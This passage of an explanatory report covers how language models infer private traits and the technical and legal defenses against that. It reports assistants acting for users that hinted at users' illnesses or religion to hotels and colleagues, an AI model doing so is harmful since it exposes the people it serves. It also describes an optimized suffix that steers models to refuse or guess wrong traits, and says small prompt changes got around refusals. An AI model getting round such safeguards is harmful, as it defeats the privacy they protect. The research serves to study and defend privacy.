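Another approach leaves the clues in place and tries to stop the observer from using them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with rewriting in a system called TRACE-RPS. The TRACE part uses a model's explanations and internal attention scores to find the revealing words, then rewrites the text. The RPS part adds a string of characters to the end that makes a model more likely to refuse to infer the writer's traits.

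To find the string, a program starts with a draft and replaces some of its tokens at random. It keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply with "I", and then with a word of refusal such as "cannot" or "apologize". In simplified form, it maximizes

log P(first word is "I") + β × log P(second word is a refusal, given "I")

where β sets how much weight the second word gets. The program needs the target model's probabilities for these words, which is practical for open models but usually not for commercial ones.

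On a set of synthetic comments, Llama 2 7B inferred 54% of traits from the original text and under 2% after the addition of a string that triggers refusals. The writer's own words stayed the same, so the meaning barely changed. But an observer can still guess after a refusal. When Yan and colleagues allowed for random guesses after refusals, accuracy with the string was 13% to 18% across the four open models in their main test.

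Some models, including Qwen2.5 7B, kept answering. For Qwen, the researchers instead searched for strings that led it to infer the wrong trait, such as "male" for a woman, which cut its accuracy from 58% to 10%. For closed models, they could use only the rewriting. On the same synthetic comments, rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 27% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 68% to 24%, about as much as Staab and colleagues' method did.

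The string is probably the easiest of these defenses to defeat. A string that Yan and colleagues developed on three Llama models also worked on two smaller ones that weren't used to develop it, but an observer who notices odd characters at the end of a message can delete them. That leaves all the original clues, except any that TRACE has removed. Like silence, a strange suffix also shows that the writer has something to hide. And because the method blocks questions about traits, there is little reason to expect it to prevent a model from naming the author.

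### Keeping personal context on the device

Personalized answers normally require the user's profile to reach the company's model. In *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, Salemi (2026) describes a system, P³, that avoids this by dividing the work between two models. A large model on the company's server receives only the question and drafts a few tokens of the answer. A small model on the user's device can read the profile, and it compares each drafted token with the one it would have chosen:

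ratio = P(drafted token) / P(most likely token)

Both probabilities come from the small model. If the ratio is below a set threshold, the small model replaces the token and discards the rest of the draft. The server's model continues from there, and the two take turns until the answer is complete.

In tests on personalized questions, the answers reached 90.3% to 95.7% of the quality that the large model achieved with the whole profile. The small model wrote only about 9% of the tokens. Attempts to link users or infer their traits succeeded only slightly more often than when the server received the question alone, with 1.5% to 3.5% additional leakage.

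The corrections can still reveal private information. If the server's model suggests a steak restaurant and the device changes "steak" to "vegan", the company learns about the user's diet. A stronger observer could collect such corrections over months, and those that improve the answer most are likely to reveal the most. The server also receives the question in the user's own words, so P³ protects a stored profile from the company but not what a model can infer from the question's wording.

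### What differential privacy guarantees

All the defenses so far rest on tests against particular observers. *Differential privacy* offers a mathematical limit that holds against any observer, however capable. Applied to text, it requires a rewriting program M to choose its output partly at random. For any two possible originals, x and x′, and any set of outputs S, the program must satisfy

P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in S)

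The number ε (epsilon) is the *privacy budget*. If ε is 0, both originals produce every output with the same probability, so the rewritten text reveals nothing about which one the user wrote. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds in favor of one original over the other by at most e^ε. That limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 22,000 when ε is 10.

Li and colleagues tested a program called DP-MLM on the same 53 transcripts. It replaces words with ones drawn at random from a language model's suggestions, and a smaller ε makes the draw more random. At ε = 10, the observers identified nobody, but none of the useful content survived. At ε = 140, the weakest setting, they identified between 4 and 10 speakers, and 59% of the useful content survived. With AURA, they identified fewer speakers than at ε = 140 and more of the useful content survived, but AURA has no formal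 privacy guarantee.

These values of ε apply to each token, and the limits add up over a text. At ε = 10, each token can leak up to 14.4 bits, so the guarantee for three tokens permits more than the 33 bits that could single out one person among everyone alive. The actual leak can be far smaller, but a guarantee this loose can't be what protected the speakers, who were safe at ε = 10 because the program had destroyed the text.

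Differential privacy with a small ε for a whole message would protect the user's traits, name and style together, even against future models. But it would also make messages with quite different meanings produce nearly the same outputs, so a chatbot couldn't tell which question it was being asked. Each additional message would also use up more of the privacy budget. Differential privacy is better suited to statistics about large groups, where the randomness added for each person mostly averages out.

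### When the answer needs the fact

People often want a chatbot to use the facts that expose them. Someone who asks whether they can take ibuprofen may get unsafe advice if they hide a pregnancy. The writer of the skip message could use the American spelling "neighbors" to make Britain seem an unlikely location, but the chatbot might then suggest calling 311, the city services number in many American cities. Mentioning the mother's chair reveals a disability in the family, but it is also the best reason for the council to act quickly.

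A user loses little by hiding a fact when the answer doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants a polite email to a landlord can leave out the tram stop without making the email worse. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes a method that removes revealing details only when the user's purpose doesn't require them. In its tests, stricter settings steadily made inferences less accurate and the text less useful, though the middle settings kept much of the usefulness. Such a method first has to identify the user's purpose. For the ibuprofen question, a mistake about which details the answer depends on could do more harm than an inference about the user would.

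Users can sometimes reveal less by asking a more general question and applying the answer themselves. For example, a user could ask which common painkillers are unsafe during pregnancy or for other groups of people, instead of describing her own symptoms at twenty weeks. But this is more work for users, who may not know which of their circumstances matter.

### Assistants that write to other people

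A user may be happy for an assistant to know about an illness but not want a hotel or a colleague to find out. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants keep such facts private when they answer messages on a user's behalf. They gave each of ten fictional users a memory of ordinary facts, then added records of one sensitive fact at a time, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then replied to routine requests about hotels, flights, meals and meetings.

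In one example, an assistant booking a room for someone with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions the illness, but the person arranging the trip could easily guess it. In other replies, the assistant asked for food with no added salt, or for a return before sundown on Friday.

Another model, playing the recipient, read only the reply and made as many as three guesses about the sender. Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive fact. They subtracted the rate at which the recipient named the fact when the memory didn't contain it. The last two columns show the results when they told the assistant not to overshare.

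| Assistant | Recipient could infer the fact, no privacy instruction | Recipient could infer the fact, with instruction | Reply stated the fact, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

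The instruction is worth giving because it reduced both kinds of leak and barely affected how often the assistants completed the task. But three of the models almost entirely stopped stating the fact and still hinted at it. These are worst-case rates. The researchers generated five replies to each request and counted a leak if any of them gave the fact away, so a single reply would leak less often.

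More reasoning didn't reliably help GPT-6.1 Sol. Removing the name of the condition from its memory made almost no difference either, since the model makes the same requests if its memory mentions insulin and glucose monitors. Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task needs, or having a second model remove hints before the message is sent. They also recommend making requests without giving the reason, since asking "Does the room have a refrigerator?" gets the same result as a request that mentions medication. If the request would be revealing even without the reason, they want the assistant to explain the risk and let the user decide whether to send it.

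### Who gains most and least

People benefit most from editing their writing when they need to hide one or two specific details from an observer who has only a short text. An employee who writes an anonymous complaint can remove a project name or a distinctive anecdote, and a model can help find clues the employee has missed. If the employee has published little, models are unlikely to recognize the style, so most of the risk comes from the content. Paraphrasing also helps peer reviewers considerably, though Opus 5.5 and Argon still named about 15% of them in the tests.

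Prolific authors gain much less from disguising their writing, because models know both their style and their usual subjects. People with long chat histories who want to hide from the company itself also gain much less. They would have to rewrite every message, and the company would still have their older messages, account data and connection data. The company receives private chats too.

Users whose questions depend on a rare or sensitive fact are in the hardest position. Someone asking about treatment for an unusual disease, or about their rights as an undocumented worker, has more to lose than most users from both a model's inferences and a vague answer. They can leave out their town and employer and avoid their usual turns of phrase, but they have to disclose the disease or their immigration status to get useful help.

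## What can companies, platforms and the law do?

People who have to disclose a sensitive fact to get useful help depend on how that fact is handled afterwards. A safeguard can try to stop a company from inferring a sensitive fact, disclosing it or using it. Suppose a chatbot's software could work out that the writer of the skip message is a carer. If it never did so, there would be no inference to leak. If it did but kept the inference private, the chatbot could mention Carer's Allowance without advertisers or employers finding out. If an insurer found out anyway, a law could still forbid it from raising the writer's premium.

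The inference itself is the hardest part to prevent. Models learn to make such inferences by learning to predict text, and a chatbot that ignored the mother's wheelchair would give worse advice. Most practical measures therefore address disclosure or use.

### Refusals and monitoring

A model that refuses to name an author may still have recognized them, so a refusal only prevents disclosure. Refusals matter most for people whose writing models can recognize but who aren't well known to the public, such as prolific Reddit users and academic reviewers. A rule against naming "private people" is hard to apply, because the model has to work out who wrote a text before it can tell whether that person is private. The model could instead refuse whenever the author seems to want anonymity. That would also protect a well-known journalist who files an anonymous complaint, but it would obstruct someone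 trying to find out who is sending them threats.

Refusals give only partial protection, since each step of Lermen and colleagues' system looks like normal use. When a model did refuse, small changes to the prompt got around the refusal. Refusals protect even less when the observer uses an *open-weight* model, whose parameters anyone can download. The observer can remove the safeguards, and no company sees what they do with the model. Zaman and Garimella's study used an open-weight model, Llama 3.3.

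By monitoring usage, a company can catch misuse that refusals miss, because it can look at many requests together. One account that summarizes ten thousand strangers' profiles stands out even if each summary looks harmless. But a recruiter or a social scientist might produce the same pattern, and a careful observer could spread the work over several companies. Monitoring also requires the company to keep and examine records of people's chats, which creates its own privacy risk.

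Safeguards that make the work slower or more expensive still help, because many observers will give up. When Li searched for the research that Anthropic's interviewees had described, each success cost less than $2. If safeguards made every attempt ten times as expensive, a success would cost up to $20. That could make a mass scam unprofitable if it earns $10 per victim, though it wouldn't stop a stalker or a state agency interested in one person. A manager with an anonymous complaint may paste it into a chatbot and ask who wrote it, and many managers would give up if the chatbot refused. A refusal could also protect an innocent employee from blame, since many of the names that Claude Fable 5.2 withheld in Desai and colleagues' tests would have been wrong.

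Companies also set rules for their customers. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI's usage policies ban classifying people by their behavior or traits, "including social scoring, profiling, or inferring sensitive attributes". The rule gives OpenAI grounds to close an account, but it doesn't cover what OpenAI does with its customers' chats.

### What companies keep, and what they sell

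A company can infer less about its users if it keeps less data, but the benefit depends on the trait. Llama 3.3 needed only about fifty messages to guess gender almost as well as it ever did. An active user can easily send that many in a month, so deleting chats after a month would do little to hide their gender. It would do more to hide their age, which took many more messages to infer. The company would also have to delete the notes it had derived from the chats, because they would still contain its inferences.

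Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a review of 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies trained their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The four with many other products routinely combined chats with data such as searches and purchases.

Jennifer King, who led the review, describes a scenario that she considers realistic, though it is not a documented case. Someone asks for heart-friendly recipes, the company's software classifies them as having a health problem, they start seeing advertisements for medication, and eventually an insurer finds out. A company could stop this chain at any step, for example by using the health clue only to suggest recipes.

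Advertising makes such limits more important. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, the day it updated its US privacy policy, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page now includes an addendum that "governs the processing of personal data through certain Ad Tools". When OpenAI announced its plans, it promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. These promises restrict what OpenAI shares more than how it uses the data, because it can still match an advertisement to a chat. Advertisers may also learn something from clicks, since a company that pays to reach people who ask about debt can guess that someone who clicks has asked about it.

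Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to personalize advertising, except those on topics such as religion, health and politics. This exception doesn't cover conversations that reveal someone's religion without being about religion. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising.

ConductAtlas also lists a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy for the rest of the world under the label "no sensitive data inference processing". The value of such a promise depends on what the company counts as sensitive. OpenAI estimates its users' ages from their chats, for instance, but EU law doesn't treat age as especially sensitive.

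### Which inferences users accept

People don't object to every inference. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, lists conclusions a model could draw and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried it on their own histories. In each of six categories, each person picked one inference that stood out, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. One inference was missing, so the participants rated 215 in total, using five-point scales.

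The participants were mostly curious rather than upset. Their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and they considered 77% of the inferences accurate. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. They were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them (1.74 on average) than with intrusive ones they had expected (3.17). One woman hadn't expected the system to be able to infer that she might be socially isolated.

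Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Type of inference | Chatbot company, to improve conversations | Advertisers, to target advertising | Outside tools, to act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

Even the nine participants with the strongest general privacy concerns gave the chatbot company an average of 3.56. Many reasoned that they had chosen to deal with that company and not the others. But the survey paired each recipient with only one purpose, so it can't show whether people would mind if the chatbot company itself used the same inferences to choose advertisements.

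The sample was small and familiar with AI. People who dislike being profiled may also have been less willing to share their ChatGPT history with such a tool, so the averages could overstate how comfortable most users would be. The differences between recipients are more convincing because the same people rated the same inferences for all three.

Participants wanted to correct false inferences, such as one that treated a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant. They wanted to restrict the use of some true inferences, including one about gender identity drawn from a question about legal records, and they wanted others to expire once the task was over. Monteiro and colleagues recommend showing users the evidence for each inference, letting them accept or reject it before the system reuses it, and asking permission for each outside recipient and purpose.

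Such controls would be better than today's memory summaries, which can omit details that the chatbot still uses. But they could become tiresome, since few people will review hundreds of guesses about themselves. Correcting a guess can also give the company new information, as when a user changes "probably Catholic" to "Jewish". Users therefore also need to be able to delete a guess without replacing it.

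### Limits on bulk access

Chatbot companies can't control text that people have posted elsewhere. Lermen and colleagues consider restricting data access the most effective short-term measure against large-scale identification. They want platforms to detect automated copying, restrict bulk exports and limit how quickly anyone can download user data.

Limiting how many profiles an observer can download could greatly slow mass collection. At one profile a second, an observer would collect 89,000 profiles, the size of the pool in the Hacker News test, in about 25 hours. At 100 profiles a day, the same job would take nearly two and a half years. Using many accounts would be faster, but it costs money and makes detection more likely. The limit would hardly affect someone investigating a single account, who needs only that account's posts and a search engine.

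Platforms could protect users better by letting them hide their posting history, so that a stranger who reads one post can't read the rest. The film-forum test showed that people are much harder to identify when there is little of their writing to compare.

These restrictions also harm legitimate work. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that academics had relied on to study the site. In 2025 it limited the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, to archiving Reddit's home page, because AI companies had been scraping posts from the archived copies. Historians, journalists and people looking for deleted evidence of abuse lose access along with the scrapers. Reddit has also licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI, so their models can still learn to recognize prolific users.

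The EU's Digital Services Act partly solves this by requiring the largest platforms to give data to researchers whom a regulator has approved. This preserves some research without publishing everyone's posts in bulk, but it doesn't help archives that are meant to be open to anyone.

### Inferred data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which can include a guess. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A stored note that a user is "probably a carer" is therefore also personal data, even if it's wrong. The user can ask to see it and have it corrected, and can stop the company from using it for direct marketing.

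Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data, including data that reveal religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. A company can process these only with explicit consent or under one of a few other exceptions. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including the name of their spouse or partner. Some of this information was published online. Readers can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse or partner, and the Court ruled that publishing such information counts as processing special-category data.

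A year later, in a case about Meta, the Court added that the rules apply even if the sensitive information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. A company therefore can't escape them by arguing that its classifier is unreliable.

The Court hasn't settled how strongly data must suggest a sensitive trait to count as special-category data. A surname, a diet or a holiday request can suggest a religion, so on the broadest reading almost every chat history qualifies. If the rules covered only stored labels, a company could keep the history and infer the label whenever it wanted. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favors reform, argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything".

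Another ruling concerns whether data without names count as personal data. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the EU's Single Resolution Board collected comments from shareholders and creditors and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the Board could match the codes to people. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court ruled that such data are personal for a recipient only if the recipient has means of identifying the people that it is reasonably likely to use. But because the Board itself could identify the writers, it had to tell them when it collected their comments that Deloitte might receive the comments.

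The same principle would apply to a chatbot company that sends coded chats to an analytics firm. But language models make it harder for the firm to argue that it can't identify anyone. If a model with web search can identify the speaker in a transcript for less than a dollar, a regulator may well decide that the firm has reasonable means of doing so. An unchanged set of chats could therefore become personal data for its holder as the tools improve.

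In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes it as an "entity-relative" standard, under which data that one company could use to identify someone wouldn't necessarily be personal for another. The EU's privacy regulators opposed the change in a joint opinion. In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) said it went against the Court's rulings and "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

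The member states sided with the regulators. Their negotiating position keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They announced it on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position, and by early December it had paused its talks because its largest party group was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The GDPR's definition therefore hasn't changed.

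The member states' text could still make inferences easier to justify. A new article would presume that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI, according to *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* by noyb, a privacy campaign group that opposes the draft. The group expects this to cover decades-old data and data about people who have never been customers. Under the current GDPR, a legitimate interest isn't enough for special-category data, so the presumption alone wouldn't let a company label its users by religion.

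### Voices, typing and emotions

The EU's AI Act adds rules that depend on which signal a system uses. It bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits age and sex, so this ban doesn't cover a program that estimates age from a voice.

A separate ban covers systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call center that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition. The law firm Freshfields notes that biometric data include keystroke patterns, and that fatigue and pain don't count as emotions. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's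 *Red Lines under EU AI Act*.

Under the AI Act, a school's tutoring chatbot therefore couldn't infer frustration from how a pupil types, but it could infer it from what the pupil writes. This distinction is strange, since wording is often the better evidence. A system that the AI Act permits can still break the GDPR, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but companies can still offer emotion recognition outside work and education, with conditions. Since August 2, 2026, they have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The heavier duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same date, but the EU postponed them. The duties for stand-alone biometric systems now start on December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

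Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same amendments widened the legal basis for processing data to detect bias. This matters because rules against sensitive inferences can obstruct attempts to find discrimination. To check whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, a company needs to know or infer which users belong to that group.

### California

California's privacy law explicitly includes in its definition of personal information the inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask what a business holds about them are entitled to see such inferences, including ones the business generated itself from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal the trade secrets behind them.

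The right to delete is weaker, because it covers only information collected from the consumer, and a business can argue that it produced an inference itself. Californians can also tell larger businesses to limit their use of sensitive information, such as data revealing religion, health or immigration status. This right applies only if the business uses that information to infer characteristics, so companies have a reason to say in their privacy policies, as OpenAI does, that they don't.

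The EU generally requires a company to have a legal justification before it processes personal data, and to get explicit consent for most commercial uses of sensitive data. California mostly lets the company start processing and gives the user a right to object, which protects only people who know about the inference and object to it.

### A chatbot that infers a religion

Suppose a user in Lyon asks a chatbot which sweets contain gelatine, when the sun sets this week, and how to ask a manager for shorter lunch breaks and an earlier finish until mid-March. None of the questions mentions religion. A Muslim observing Ramadan might ask all three, but so might a vegetarian who wants to leave work in time to photograph the sunset.

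As an invented example, suppose 8% of the chatbot's users in France are Muslim, and Muslims are 4, 5 and 4 times as likely as other users to ask the first, second and third questions, after allowing for overlap between them. The probability that this user is Muslim rises from 8% to 26% after the first question, 63% after the second and 87% after the third. The table shows how the law would probably treat what the company does next. The last column is for a user in California.

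| What the company does | GDPR | AI Act's biometric ban | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the questions and stores the chat | Personal data; disputed whether it already reveals religion | Doesn't apply | Personal information |
| Saves "probably Muslim" in its memory | Special category; normally needs explicit consent | Doesn't apply | Sensitive; the user can ask to see it |
| Uses the note to choose advertisements | Normally needs explicit consent for this purpose | Doesn't apply | The user can tell the company to stop |
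| Infers the religion from the user's accent | Special category; normally needs explicit consent | Banned | Sensitive if it is stored in a profile |

The GDPR still applies to the saved note even though it has a 13% chance of being wrong. Meta's promise not to use conversations about religion for advertising might not cover these conversations, because their explicit topics are sweets, sunsets and working hours.

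The law is hardest to apply to an inference that nobody records. If a model infers that a user is Muslim and only becomes more likely to suggest halal restaurants, the user has no label to inspect or correct, and a regulator would have to test the chatbot with many similar users to detect the pattern. The user may welcome the suggestion, but it becomes harmful if it discloses their religion to a colleague reading the same screen.

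### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over the conclusions companies draw from it. They cite limits that the EU's Court of Justice has placed on data protection rights. For example, an exam candidate can see the examiner's comments but can't use the right to correct personal data to change a wrong answer.

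The proposed right would apply to high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. Once the inference was drawn, the person it concerns could challenge it if it was unreasonable.

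The proposed right would make a company justify an inference before the individual has to challenge it. One objection is that regulators could already demand this under the GDPR, which requires fair processing and accurate data. But under those general principles, the individual has to argue that an inference was unfair, usually without knowing how the company drew it.

Companies would also object that explaining a method exposes trade secrets and helps people cheat it. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that lawmakers would have to balance the right against trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Proving reliability is a harder problem, because a company can't measure how often it guesses religion correctly without finding out the real religion of at least some users.

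Accuracy also doesn't protect someone who wanted to keep the fact private. The proposal addresses this by requiring the inference to be acceptable as well as reliable, but people disagree about what is acceptable. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study disagreed even about inferences in the same category, so any general rule would forbid some inferences that people want and allow others that they resent.

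The proposal is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a model can draw many small inferences in a conversation and nobody could justify each one in advance. It is much better suited to a fixed system with a defined purpose, such as ChatGPT's age prediction. OpenAI would have to explain why the times of day when someone uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss are a fair basis for restricting their account, and show how often the system mistakes adults for minors.
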